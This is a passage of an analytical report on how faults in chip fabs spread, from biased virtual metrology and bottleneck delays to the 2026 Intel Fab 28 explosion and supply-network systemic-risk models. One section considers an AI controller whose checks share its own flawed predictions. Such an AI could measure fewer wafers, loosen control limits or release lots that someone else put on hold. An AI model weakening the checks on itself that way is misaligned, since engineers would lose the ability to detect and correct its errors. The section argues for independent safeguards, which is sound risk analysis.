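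Engineers can check this controller with one line of algebra. A neural network that chooses settings may respond differently in every operating condition, so it has no single b to compare with the tool, and engineers would have to test it across its whole range. An unstable controller is easy to notice, though, because its wafers swing from one side of the target to the other by growing amounts and should cross any sensible limit within a few runs.

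### When the prediction is wrong

A stable controller can do more damage if it receives bad data. Because physical measurement is slow and expensive, many fabs use virtual metrology, which predicts a wafer's properties from the tool's sensor data. *Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process* (2021) explains that these predictions can feed directly into run-to-run control, so their accuracy limits how well the controller works.

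Suppose the trenches are at their target depth of 100 nanometres, but virtual metrology begins to read 3 nanometres too low. The controller receives a value of 97 and lengthens the etch. With L = 0.5 and an accurate b, the next trench is 101.5 nanometres deep but reads as 98.5. The one after that is 102.25 deep and reads as 99.25. Eventually the trenches settle at 103 nanometres and the readings at 100. In general, if the prediction equals the true value plus a constant bias d, the controller settles where y + d = T, so the true result is T − d.

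So the controller has moved an on-target process off target, but the event appears in its own records as a brief disturbance followed by a successful correction. The stability condition doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the process will settle somewhere. Making the controller more responsive would only bring the process to the wrong depth sooner.

Repairs and wear make such biases likely. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Samsung engineers, tested virtual metrology on two sets of real data from an etching process. The team trained models on the earliest quarter of the wafers and ran them on later ones. In the smaller dataset, the typical error of a fixed linear model rose more than sevenfold, from 0.17 on wafers made fairly soon after the training period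 to 1.30 on the latest ones. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, did no better, with its error rising from 0.18 to 1.30. In one stretch of the data, the true dimension jumped to a new level while the fixed models' predictions stayed near the old one. A controller that relied on those predictions would not have corrected the shift.

Models that kept learning from new measurements stayed much more accurate. The team's own method had an error of 0.16 on the earlier wafers and 0.21 on the latest. On the other dataset, the fixed linear model was poor from the start and grew only slightly worse. Even the best method explained only about a fifth of the variation among the latest wafers in that dataset.

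These results probably overstate how well the updating methods would work in production, because the test supplied the true value after every prediction. Choi and colleagues note that fabs typically measure only a sample of wafers, so a model in production would have to wait longer for each correction. Virtual metrology is attractive mainly because it lets a fab make fewer physical measurements, but it needs those measurements to stay accurate.

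### Bottlenecks and time limits

Faults can also spread as delay, even when every wafer stays within its permitted range. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis using data from Bosch's fab in Reutlingen, Germany, found that half of the products spent more than 70% of their time in the fab waiting. In INFICON's *Commonly Reported Wafer Fab Cycle Time Contributors*, people in the industry consistently named equipment downtime as what slows their fabs most.

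A stoppage does the most harm at the bottleneck, the tool or group of tools with the least spare capacity, because the whole line can produce no faster than the bottleneck does. Suppose the bottleneck is a single tool that is normally busy 97% of the time, and a false alarm stops it for 12 hours. Wafers keep arriving, so when the tool restarts it has about 11.6 hours of extra work and only 3% of its time free to clear it. Catching up takes 16 days. A tool that is normally busy 80% of the time would catch up in two days.

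Queues are long near full capacity even without a stoppage. Keith and colleagues, who work for the equipment maker Applied Materials, use a standard formula in which the average wait at a machine is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the machine is busy. This factor rises from 4 at 80% to about 32 at 97%. A scheduler that gets slightly more output from a busy tool can therefore make its queue much longer.

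Rare, long breakdowns can delay production more than frequent, short ones, even when tools are down for the same share of the time. Keith and colleagues simulated groups of identical tools that were all available 85% of the time. With five tools and breakdowns that lasted eight hours on average, a batch of wafers took 6.6 times its processing time to get through. When breakdowns were rarer but lasted about two and a half days, it took 27 times its processing time. With 20 tools, the figures were 2.5 and 6.1 times, because the other tools could take on more of the work.

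Predictive maintenance is therefore useful if it replaces long breakdowns with short planned stops, even if total downtime doesn't fall. But the benefit of having 20 tools depends on most of them continuing to run. In these simulations each tool broke down independently, but a fault in shared software could stop all 20 at once.

Some delays ruin wafers because, after certain steps, a bare surface starts to oxidize or pick up contamination. Engineers therefore limit how long a wafer may wait before a later step. INFICON's *Managing Time Constraints between Process Steps in Wafer Fabs* gives the example of a 24-hour limit before a step that takes one hour. At most 24 lots should be waiting at a time, and preferably fewer in case the tool breaks down. If 24 lots arrived together and the tool then stopped for six hours, the last five would miss the limit, putting 125 wafers at risk even if nothing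 else broke.

*Integrating Critical Queue Time Constraints into SMT2020 Simulation Models* (Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues, 2020) tested scheduling rules in a simulated fab with 913 tools and ten products. Each product had between 12 and 42 stretches of production that lots had to finish within a time limit. Under a rule that ignored the limits, lots overran them 17.5% of the time. Giving priority to lots that were running out of time cut this to about 9%, with almost no effect on output.

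Those percentages can't be realistic scrap rates, even though Kopp and colleagues say that fabs are likely to scrap late lots. The average product in the simulation has about 27 time-limited stretches, so with a 9% chance of violation in each, fewer than one lot in ten would finish without a violation. Real fabs must either do much better or accept many lots that are slightly late. The simulation's comparison between rules is therefore more useful than the percentages themselves.

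A fab can also hold lots back before they enter a time-limited stretch. In a harder version of the simulation, with extra limits around the busiest lithography tools, strict holding combined with the priority rule cut violations from about 14% to 9% and lengthened the average time in the fab by less than a day. But when Kopp and colleagues used the same holding thresholds with the rule that ignored time limits, the average time for ordinary lots rose from 38 days to 64. The safeguard nearly stalled production because the scheduling rule served a different goal.

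People can't easily decide one by one which lots to admit. In *Production Scheduling with Queue-time Constraints*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2014) designed a scheduling model to make these decisions. They gave it five minutes to reach each set of decisions and fresh data every ten minutes. The paper cites research that names unreliable tools and breakdowns as a main cause of queue-time violations. An AI scheduler that treated every tool as dependable would fill the time-limited stretches and produce excellent figures until the first long breakdown, when it would lose many lots.

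### What stops a fault

Fabs had defences against such faults long before anyone proposed giving AI more control. Software compares sensor readings and measurements with control limits, the boundaries of normal behaviour. *The Evolution of AI Applications for Process Control* (Holt, 2025), a presentation from the software company PDF Solutions, lists the usual responses to an abnormal reading: send an email, hold the lot or stop the tool. Only stopping the tool ends wafers' exposure to the fault at once. An email leaves the tool running until someone reads it. But stopping a bottleneck tool over a false alarm delays the whole line, so fabs have a reason to prefer the milder responses.

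Putting a lot on hold keeps suspect wafers from going further. KLA (2018) describes how fabs that make chips for cars quarantine the affected lots and inspect every wafer before releasing it, scrapping it or diverting it to a less demanding use. These fabs typically need 50% more inspection and measurement capacity than fabs that make consumer chips, partly because they check at more points along the line, which leaves fewer lots at risk between checks. But if a lot is partway through steps that must be finished within a time limit, the hold itself may ruin it.

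Independent measurement, in which a separate instrument examines the wafer itself, is the best defence against biased predictions. It would show a true depth of 103 nanometres even if virtual metrology had predicted 100 with high confidence. But it covers only the wafers that someone chooses to measure.

Hardware interlocks are the crudest defence and the hardest for software to override. These physical switches and circuits cut off the gas when a door opens, for example, or the power when a chamber overheats, whatever the recipe calls for. They can keep an AI error from starting a fire or wrecking a machine, but they do little to protect the wafers, because etching 3 nanometres too deep isn't a safety hazard and doesn't trigger them.

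### When the same AI controls and checks

Equipment makers now want to combine these functions. In a conference talk on *Agentic AI for Yield Management*, Mingyuan Zhao of Applied Materials proposes a system that detects excursions, ranks the likely causes, and either recommends a response or carries it out. The responses include holding and releasing lots, rerouting work, changing which wafers the fab measures, and adjusting recipes. Zhao says the system would operate within approved rules and leave an audit trail. People still validate what such systems do, according to Rajendiran's summary of a 2026 keynote by Holt.

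The case for using AI here is strong when the AI is right. Engineers currently piece together the history of a bad lot from several separate programs, and every hour they save means fewer wafers exposed to the fault. AI may well also notice small drifts that fixed limits miss.

A fault can go undetected if the AI's checks rely on the same predictions as its control. Suppose virtual metrology underestimates etch depth by 3 nanometres after a repair. The AI adjusts the etch until the predicted depth matches the target, and its monitoring detects no error because it uses the same prediction. If the AI also chooses which wafers to measure based on predicted risk, it may send fewer from that tool because their predicted risk is low. There would then be less data to correct the bias, and it would last longer.

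A check that shares the controller's flaw adds little protection, just as a second generator does if it runs on the same contaminated fuel. If the check misses half of the controller's errors and an unrelated check would miss one in 100, it lets through fifty times as many. Adding more checks with the same flaw would barely help.

Interlocks would still work, since they don't depend on the AI. Control limits would work if they applied to something other than the prediction. In the example, the trench depth looks normal, but the etching time has risen by about 3%. An engineer who capped the change at 2% would limit the error to about 2 nanometres, and an alarm on the cap would reveal that something was wrong. But the AI must not be able to change the cap. Holt describes software that adjusts control limits automatically after maintenance. This makes sense because a repaired tool may run differently,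 but it loosens the check just when virtual metrology is most likely to be out of date.

Physical measurement would remain useful as long as the AI did not choose every wafer to be measured. If the fab measured a random 2% of all wafers, it would catch a bad one after about 50 bad wafers on average, or two and a half hours at 20 wafers an hour. The chance of measuring none of the 240 wafers in the earlier example would be less than 1%. However, one measurement might not be enough to distinguish a very small bias from normal variation. Semiconductor Digest's *Process Watch* accepts that measuring less can make financial sense, but advises fabs to always calculate how many more lots this would put at risk.

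Lot holds are the most doubtful of the four. A hold depends on an alarm, so it fails whenever the alarm does, and an AI that can release lots can also undo someone else's hold. A fab could let the AI place holds without approval but require a person to lift them. That would be slower, and held lots would pile up during a run of false alarms, including some that can wait only a limited time.

### Two faults at TSMC

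Two accidents at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, show that obvious faults behave differently from ones that are hard to notice. Neither of TSMC's statements about the accidents mentions AI.

On the evening of 3 August 2018, a computer virus spread through TSMC's plants in Taiwan. TSMC (2018) traced the outbreak to a mistake made while installing software for a new tool, which spread the virus when the tool was connected to the company's network. The virus affected both computer systems and fab tools, and some fabs were hit harder than others. TSMC had restored about 80% of the affected tools by the afternoon of 5 August, and it restored the rest the next day. It expected the incident to reduce that quarter's revenue by about 3%.

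The other accident began when a supplier delivered a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires. TSMC (2019) found that the batch contained an abnormally treated component, which created a foreign polymer and damaged wafers at one plant, Fab 14B. Production continued, and TSMC discovered the problem only when the wafers' yield departed from normal. It then scrapped more wafers than it had first estimated. The company estimated that it lost about $550 million in revenue that quarter, or roughly 7.5% of what it would otherwise have expected.

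Contaminated photoresist at one fab cost TSMC more than the virus that hit several. Its annual report for 2019 records a loss of NT$3.4 billion from the photoresist and NT$2.6 billion from the virus. In terms of the exposure formula, the virus affected many tools for a short time, because everybody notices when machines stop. The photoresist affected fewer tools, but they kept running normally, so it went on damaging wafers until the results came in. TSMC responded by inspecting wafers more closely during production and tightening its control of incoming materials, both of which help it find faults sooner.

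An AI error could resemble either case. A crashed scheduler would be obvious within minutes, like the virus, while a biased prediction would take longer to notice, like the photoresist. The worst case would be an error that goes unnoticed in a controller shared by many tools, because it could affect as much of the plant as the virus did and take as long to detect as the photoresist.

Both losses were temporary for TSMC. It expected to recover the delayed 2018 shipments in the following quarter and to replace the wafers scrapped in early 2019 by the middle of that year. It forecast that the contamination would lower its 2019 gross margin by only 0.2 percentage points. These figures exclude any losses the delays caused its customers.

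## How far does the loss of one plant travel?

When a chip plant stops, its customers usually wait longer, pay more or buy from someone else, and most of them keep working. But sometimes the loss spreads much further, as in 2021, when a fire at a Japanese chip plant worsened a shortage that was already stopping car factories on several continents. How far a stoppage spreads depends on whether customers can get the same part elsewhere, how much stock they hold and how long the repair takes. The cause matters much less, so accidents that didn't involve AI are still useful evidence.

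### The explosion at Intel's Fab 28

On 14 October 2026, an explosion at Fab 28, Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killed two workers and seriously injured a third. Workers were unloading a gas cylinder from a truck when its neck blew out, according to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026). Police suspected a faulty cylinder, and the fire service said the fire involved nitrogen trifluoride, a toxic gas that fabs use to clean their tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two killed, one seriously hurt in explosion at Intel’s chip plant*. The suspected cause does not involve AI.

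The cylinder had not yet reached any chipmaking tool, but Intel closed the plant for about two weeks. Its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, expected this to cut fourth-quarter revenue by about $300 million and gross margin by two percentage points. He expected a similar revenue loss in the first quarter of 2027. The estimate for the two quarters was still about $600 million on 3 December, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Intel возобновил работы по строительству нового завода в Кирьят-Гате* (2026). Globes calls this the worst documented damage to any Intel factory.

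The loss is small for Intel as a whole. The company took in $16.5 billion in the third quarter, according to 全天候科技's *英特尔暴跌！Q4指引远逊预期，以色列工厂爆炸，PC需求疲软，AI芯片供应受限* (2026), so $600 million is a little under 2% of two quarters' revenue. But it is nearly a quarter of two weeks' revenue, which is a lot for one plant among several, so the estimate may cover more than two weeks of missing output. When Zinsner gave the estimate, Intel was still working out which unfinished wafers in the plant were usable.

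Intel's shares fell more than 20% in after-hours trading after it announced these figures, according to 全天候科技, but most of that fall probably had causes other than the explosion. Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15–16 billion, while analysts had expected about $17 billion. The explosion accounts for only about a fifth of the gap between the middle of Intel's range and the analysts' figure. Intel blamed most of the rest on weak demand for PCs.

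Customers who buy server processors are most at risk. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the shutdown would reduce fourth-quarter shipments of server chips made with the company's 10-nanometre process (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* reports that shipments will also be lower in the first quarter of 2027. If the whole $300 million came from server chips, it would equal about 4% of the $7.3 billion that Intel's data-centre business earned in the third quarter.

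It's harder to tell which customers went without. Tan said that manufacturing problems with a newer process and an industry-wide shortage of the substrates on which Intel mounts its latest processors also limited the supply of server chips. Intel was already failing to meet demand in the third quarter, which ended more than two weeks before the explosion. A customer whose order arrives late in December may never learn which problem delayed it.

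An executive at a US company that builds systems with Intel's chips told Martin that he hadn't seen the shortages Intel described. He suspected that computer makers such as Dell had secured enough chips for ordinary business customers, while the largest cloud companies were asking for everything Intel had. But he spoke to Martin roughly two weeks after the explosion, before many of the missing chips would have been due. His account mainly suggests that during a shortage, customers with firm allocations can still get enough chips while others wait.

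### How many days of demand go unmet

A simple rule gives a rough idea of what a stoppage does to a customer who relies on the plant for a particular part:

days of demand unmet = (1 − share replaced) × days stopped − days of stock

If the result is negative, the customer has enough stock and the shortfall is zero. The share replaced is the fraction of the lost supply that the customer can get from another company or from another plant of the same company.

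If a plant stops for 14 days and its customers can replace 20% of the lost output, they lose 11.2 days of supply. A customer with 10 days of stock would be short by 1.2 days, which a little overtime could recover. One with 3 days of stock would be short by 8.2 days and might have to idle its assembly line for more than a week.

Once the stock has run out, the shortfall grows much faster than the stoppage. If the same plant stops for 28 days instead of 14, the customer with 10 days of stock is short by 12.4 days, about ten times as much. So a series of two-week stoppages that customers barely noticed would be little help in predicting the effects of a month-long one.

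Spoiled wafers have the same effect as extra days of closure. Suppose a wafer takes 12 weeks to pass through the fab, and the wafers in progress are spread evenly along the line. If the fab scraps 10% of them, it loses 10% of 12 weeks' output, or about eight days' worth. Adding that loss to a two-week closure raises the shortfall for the customer with 10 days of stock from 1.2 days to nearly 8.

This also helps explain how a two-week closure can reduce revenue in two quarters. A wafer that was nearly finished in mid-October would have become a saleable chip within weeks, while one that had just been started would have reached customers in the new year. Customers may therefore still be affected long after the plant has reopened.

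An AI error could cause this second kind of loss while every tool kept running. If a controller damaged 10% of the wafers in the same fab before anyone noticed, customers would lose about eight days of supply. They would also get less warning than they would from an explosion, which makes the news on the same day.

The rule treats all days of stock as equally useful, but a warehouse full of one chip doesn't help a customer who has run out of another. It also assumes that the supplier spreads the loss evenly, and the account from Martin's executive suggests otherwise. If a plant loses half its output and its largest customers receive their full orders, the remaining customers lose more than half of theirs.

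### Other fires in 2026

Several other plants in the chip industry's supply chain caught fire in 2026. An SK Hynix memory-chip site in Cheongju, South Korea, had two fires in less than two weeks, and thousands of workers had to evacuate (Tsai, 2026, *Second fire in less than two weeks*). There was also a fire at a GlobalWafers plant in Novara, Italy, that makes silicon wafers (Chen, 2026, *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*). In Taiwan, fires struck a site of Episil-Precision, which grows thin crystal layers on wafers (Huang, 2026, *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity*), and a Panasonic plant that makes laminates, the insulating sheets inside circuit boards (Evertiq, 2026, *Two dead after Panasonic CCL plant fire*).

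| Plant | Date | Known loss of supply | Return to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Cheongju | June | Operations disrupted, size unclear | Unclear |
| GlobalWafers, Novara | 20 July | Fire on the line for 8-inch wafers | Partial restart after eight weeks |
| Intel, Kiryat Gat | 14 October | About $600 million of revenue | Closed for about two weeks |
| Episil-Precision, Hsinchu | 28 October | Under 10% of the company's capacity | Restart planned within two weeks |
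| Panasonic, Hukou | 4 November | About 4% of world supply of high-end laminate | Unclear in early November |

These figures are not directly comparable because Episil's is a share of one company's capacity, while Panasonic's is a share of the world market. Even so, the differences in recovery time are large enough to matter. If a customer can replace 20% of the lost supply and has 10 days of stock, a two-week stoppage leaves it 1.2 days short, but an eight-week stoppage leaves it nearly 35 days short. GlobalWafers was slightly ahead of its recovery schedule when it announced the partial restart, so its customers at least had a date to plan around.

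The Panasonic case shows that a plant's share of world supply can understate how hard its output would be to replace. The 4% is the product of two estimates by the market researcher TrendForce, reported by Evertiq: Panasonic's MEGTRON brand has about 20% of the market for high-end laminate, and the Hukou plant has about 20% of MEGTRON's capacity. If board makers could use any brand, the world's other plants would need to make only about 4% more to replace Hukou's output. But if they needed MEGTRON, Panasonic's other four sites would have to make about 25% more.

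The true figure probably lies between these two and depends on the grade of laminate. A board maker that has designed and tested a high-speed circuit around one material can't simply switch to another, though older grades may have more substitutes. Two Taiwanese newspapers disagreed about which grades the plant mainly made, so even people close to the industry were unsure how hard its output would be to replace.

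There is little public sign that any of these fires forced customers to stop production. That is somewhat reassuring, but companies have reasons to keep such problems quiet. *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) cites a supply-chain source who said some companies were reluctant even to discuss shortages because they feared suppliers would redirect their parts to someone else. A server maker short of laminate might therefore deliver late without saying why.

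### How a fire at Renesas reached carmakers

The effects were much easier to see after a fire in March 2021 at the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese company that made nearly a third of the world's microcontrollers for cars. These small processors run parts such as brakes, airbags and engines. Renesas said an electrical fault in a plating tool started the fire, which burned a small part of one clean room. About two thirds of the affected line's output went to the car industry.

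Renesas restarted production after 29 days and returned to its earlier capacity after 97. If output rose steadily between those two dates, the plant lost the equivalent of about 63 days of production. A customer with 10 days of stock who could replace 20% of the loss would have been short by about 40 days of supply.

Carmakers could not easily absorb this because the chip shortage had begun months earlier. They had cut their chip orders when car sales collapsed early in the pandemic, and chipmakers had given the freed capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Demand for cars then recovered faster than carmakers expected. In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce that year's production by 7.7 million vehicles and the industry's revenue by $210 billion.

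The fire explains at most a small part of that total. Carmakers had already been cutting production before it, the winter storm in Texas had stopped several chip plants a month earlier, and outbreaks of COVID-19 later closed factories in Southeast Asia that package chips. The Renesas case is good evidence that a chip shortage can stop production in a different industry, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many fewer cars get built because of one fire, since nobody can observe the same year without the fire.

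Stockpiled chips delayed the effect of the 2021 shortage on Toyota but did not prevent it. The Naka plant had also stopped for about three months after the March 2011 earthquake, and Toyota then asked its suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, as Reuters reported in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (2021). Toyota therefore kept its lines running in early 2021 while many competitors cut production. But the shortage outlasted the stock, and in August Toyota announced that it would cut its planned global production for September by about 40%.

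The car shortage was a sector disruption by the definitions used here, because it crossed from one industry into another and outlasted most buffers but did not stop Renesas from repairing the plant. A small part held up much more valuable products, which can happen whenever the customer has no substitute. A carmaker that lacks one $10 microcontroller can't deliver a $30,000 car, and may also stop buying the seats, tyres and glass for it.

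### Evidence from natural disasters

Famous accidents can give a distorted picture because journalists rarely cover plant closures that had no consequences. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying large numbers of firms and treating natural disasters as random stoppages. Floods hit suppliers regardless of whether their customers were already in trouble, so any later difference between customers with a flooded supplier and similar customers without one is probably due to the flood.

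Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, applied this method to major disasters in the United States over about three decades. They identified suppliers from filings in which listed firms had to name any customer that accounted for more than a tenth of their sales. They left out customers near the affected supplier, because the disaster could have harmed them directly.

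Barrot and Sauvagnat found that when a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. The effect came mainly from suppliers of specific inputs, which are hard to buy elsewhere. If the supplier's product was easy to replace, there was little or no effect on its customers. They measured specificity in several ways, such as whether the supplier's goods trade on an open exchange, how much it spends on research and how many patents it holds.

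When a customer produced less because one supplier had failed, it also bought less from its other suppliers, and their sales growth fell too. In total, customers lost about $2.40 in sales for every dollar the affected supplier lost.

That number measures lost dollars, so it isn't a propagation ratio above 1, which would imply that losses grow without limit. The propagation ratio counts failures, and a customer whose growth drops from 10% to 7% hasn't failed. The dollar loss is larger mainly because finished products cost more than their parts. It would keep growing at each step only if the customer's own customers were equally unable to do without its products.

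Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, followed the losses from Japan's 2011 earthquake further, using records of the suppliers and customers of a very large number of Japanese firms, including small ones. Among firms outside the disaster area, they compared those that had suppliers or customers inside it with those that had neither. Sales growth over the following year was about 3.6 percentage points lower for firms with an affected supplier and about 2.9 points lower for firms with an affected customer.

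Carvalho and colleagues also found effects on firms two or more steps away, such as the customers of an affected supplier's customers, though on average the effect weakened with each step. The four hardest-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of Japan's output, but the researchers estimate that the disaster, including its spread through supply chains, lowered the country's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, which is a serious loss but far from a general collapse.

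Customers seem able to replace only a very small share of lost supplies at first. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) studied the American factories of Japanese companies after the same earthquake. These factories imported many of their parts from Japan. When imports fell, the factories' output fell by about the same percentage, which suggests that they found almost no substitutes in the months after the earthquake. The 20% share in the earlier examples may therefore be too high for a customer that depends on one parent company's parts.

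All three studies measure averages, and most disasters last days or weeks. Customers in the American study lost a few percentage points of growth on average, but many may have lost nothing while a few stopped completely. Chips are also more specific than most goods. A steel buyer can often switch mills, while a company that switches to a different processor may have to redesign a circuit board and rewrite software. For advanced chips, the studies of specific inputs are probably a better guide than the averages for all suppliers.

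Supply lost to a regional disruption can be harder to replace than supply lost from one plant, because nearby competitors may stop as well. The Iran war of 2026 was a disruption of this kind. Qatar normally produces roughly a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers, and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. Liquid helium slowly boils away in storage, so a fab can't stockpile enough for a year. It can recycle some of the gas, but only if it has already installed the equipment.

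Reliable estimates of how far the war's disruptions spread may take years; Carvalho and colleagues published their study ten years after the earthquake. Researchers will also have to separate the war's effects from those of the AI boom, which was raising prices and delaying deliveries at the same time. A gas cylinder closed Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat, where, according to Globes, the company had worried during the war about a missile strike.

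### Why a tight market carries a loss further

The explosion at Fab 28 came at a bad time for server makers, because the plant makes chips on a process that was already short of capacity, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast*. A year before the explosion, Intel (2025) had said that demand was outpacing supply and would probably continue to do so into 2026. In July 2026 it raised the prices of some server processors by more than $1,000, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs*. The same month, the server-board maker Inventec warned that gaps in the supply of parts would widen and could reduce shipments, according to Lee.

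A shortage reduces both protective terms in the shortfall rule. Customers can replace less of the lost supply because other suppliers have already sold what they can make, and they have less stock because they have been using it up. If a customer could replace 20% of a two-week loss and had 10 days of stock, it would be short by 1.2 days. If it could replace nothing and had 3 days of stock, the same loss would leave it short by 11 days, about nine times as much.

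Long-term contracts can have a similar effect. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies were under pressure to commit to buying server processors far in advance. Such contracts protect the companies that sign them, but they leave less on the open market for a customer that loses its usual source.

A busy fab also takes much longer to catch up, for the same reason as a busy bottleneck tool. After a two-week closure, a fab needs about eight weeks to recover if 20% of its capacity is normally free, but about 15 months if only 3% is. TSMC expected to recover its delayed 2018 shipments within a quarter, but a fully booked fab would struggle to do so. It may never make up some of the lost output, because customers may cancel their orders while they wait.

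New plants can't open soon enough to help. Intel is building another plant, Fab 38, on the same site, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it could start production in late 2028 and reach 25,000 wafers a month by early 2030, according to NEWSru.co.il. Intel hasn't confirmed these dates. Even on that schedule, customers short of chips in early 2027 will have to rely on existing plants.

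The effect of losing a plant depends partly on demand for its chips. Fab 28 also makes laptop processors, and PC sales were falling because memory chips had become so expensive. PC makers were cutting their stocks of parts to match, and Intel expected its revenue from PC chips to drop by 20% in the fourth quarter. A PC maker that needs fewer processors can probably tolerate a two-week gap in supply from the same explosion.

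Falling demand for one product can free capacity to supply customers of another. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* reports that Intel has moved some capacity from consumer chips to server chips. Falling PC demand might let it move more, if the server chips can use the same processes and tools. The share of lost output that gets replaced therefore depends partly on management, since a company with flexible plants can choose which customers bear the loss.

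Shortages elsewhere can also hide the effect of an accident. A server needs processors, memory and circuit boards, and the scarcest of these limits how many servers a company can build. If a company has enough memory for 90 servers and enough processors for 100, losing the processors for five servers doesn't reduce the number it can build. The loss would matter once the company had memory for more than 95. If server production doesn't fall in the months after an accident, the lost part may have been easy to replace, or another part may have been scarcer.

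Customers can suffer in the same way without any accident. By November 2026, HP and Dell were struggling to secure circuit boards for 2027 because makers of AI servers were taking so much of the capacity, according to TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards*. One supplier said some orders were taking up to 30 months. Canon doubled its estimate of the medical equipment sales it would lose to the board shortage, to about ¥90 billion. Demand for AI servers had already caused a shortage that affected medical equipment. TechRadar published its account eight days after the Panasonic fire, but counting Canon's expected losses as damage from the fire would greatly overstate how far the fire's effects spread.

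If an AI error closed one plant, how far the loss spread would probably depend most on how specific the plant's product is. If customers can buy the same thing elsewhere, a long repair and low stocks matter little. If they can't, the outcome depends on whether the plant reopens before their stocks run out. In a tight market, even a fairly ordinary chip can be as hard to replace as a specific one, because other buyers may already have taken the equivalents.

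Once a plant has stopped, customers can do little about specificity or repair time, and stock helps only if they built it up beforehand. Building stock is cheap when chips are plentiful. During a shortage, a company that adds ten days of stock takes those chips from other buyers, who then have less protection against the next accident.

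## When are two failures worse than the sum of both?

Two failures do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects when each firm could have replaced the other. A customer that loses one of its two suppliers can order more from the other, but a customer that loses both has to stop. In computer models of whole economies, the damage from most pairs of failures adds up, but a very small number of pairs bring down almost the whole economy. The models leave out inventories, prices and imports, so they are better at explaining why some joint failures are so bad than at predicting how much a country would lose.

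Economists can learn little about particular pairs of firms from floods and earthquakes, because they observe only the combinations that happened to fail. But if researchers know which firms buy from which, they can simulate a shutdown of any two.

### How the models trace a stopped firm

Tax offices in some countries have this information because firms report value added tax on their sales to one another. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2022) uses such records from Hungary to calculate the Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI). A firm's ESRI is the share of the network's output that is lost in the model when that firm stops operating.

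The calculation sets the firm's output to zero and follows the effects in both directions along the supply chain. A supplier that sold 10% of its output to the stopped firm cuts production by 10% and buys less from its own suppliers.

The stopped firm's customers lose an input, and the effect depends on whether they can work without it. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) gives a carpenter's nails as an example of an essential input and food for a factory's cafeteria as a non-essential one. A firm can produce only as much as its scarcest essential input allows, so a carpenter who loses half her nails and half her timber can still make half her usual number of tables. A shortage of non-essential inputs reduces output only in proportion to what the firm spends on them.

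Customers in the model can also replace some of what they lost:

share of an input lost = share bought from the supplier × share of the supplier's output lost × σ

Here σ measures how hard the supplier is to replace. It equals the supplier's normal sales divided by what its industry can still produce, capped at 1. If a firm with 10% of the valve market stops production, the rest of the industry still makes 90%, so σ is 10/90, or about 11%. A customer that bought all its valves from that firm loses 11% of them and finds the rest elsewhere. If the firm had half the market, σ would be 50/50 = 1, and the customer would find no replacements.

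The program repeats these steps for the customers' customers and the suppliers' suppliers until production levels barely change. For each firm, it keeps the larger of the loss from missing inputs and the loss from missing demand. The ESRI is the sum of these losses, weighted by each firm's sales.

### Hungary's critical core

Diem and colleagues simulated stopping each of the 91,595 firms in Hungary's 2017 supply network, one at a time. A firm's ESRI is the share of the network's output lost when it stops. The top 32 firms each had an ESRI of about 23%, but only 165 firms were above 1%, and the median was about two millionths. The top 32 accounted for 45% of total risk, measured as the sum of every firm's ESRI.

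Size was a poor guide to which firms belonged to this core. Some of the 32 were thousands of times larger than others, yet stopping any of them had almost the same effect. About two thirds of them depended on one another for critical supplies, so when one stopped, the others stopped too. The rest supplied that group. A small company can therefore be as critical as a large one if it is the only source of something the large one needs. The core included energy companies, electronics makers and firms that repair machinery.

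In one experiment, Diem and colleagues cut the output of the electronic components industry by 18% in three ways: by reducing all 69 firms' output equally, by closing one firm, and by cutting another firm's output by 59%. The effects on other industries differed drastically, partly because component makers buy different inputs and serve different customers. The total loss of a country's component output is therefore a poor guide to what will happen next.

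When Diem and colleagues dropped the assumption that customers can replace suppliers, the core grew from 32 firms to 743, and the loss from stopping one of them rose from 23% to about 30%. In the original model, losing any one of hundreds of firms is harmless only because its competitors can take over, which they can't do if they have stopped too.

### An example with three firms

Suppose firm C buys half of its chips from A and half from B. If A stops, B has enough spare capacity to replace 80% of A's deliveries, so C is short of 10% of its chips and makes 10% less. The same happens if B stops. If both stop, C makes nothing.

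Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, measure this effect with an amplification factor, α:

α = loss when both stop / (loss when A stops + loss when B stops)

In the example, counting only C's output, α is 100/(10 + 10) = 5. Two other cases show when failures merely add up, or do less than that:

| What A and B supply to C | A stops | B stops | Both stop | α |
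|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chip, 80% replaceable | 10% | 10% | 100% | 5 |
| Same chip, nothing replaceable | 50% | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Different chips, both essential | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

In the last case, the second failure does no further harm because C has already stopped.

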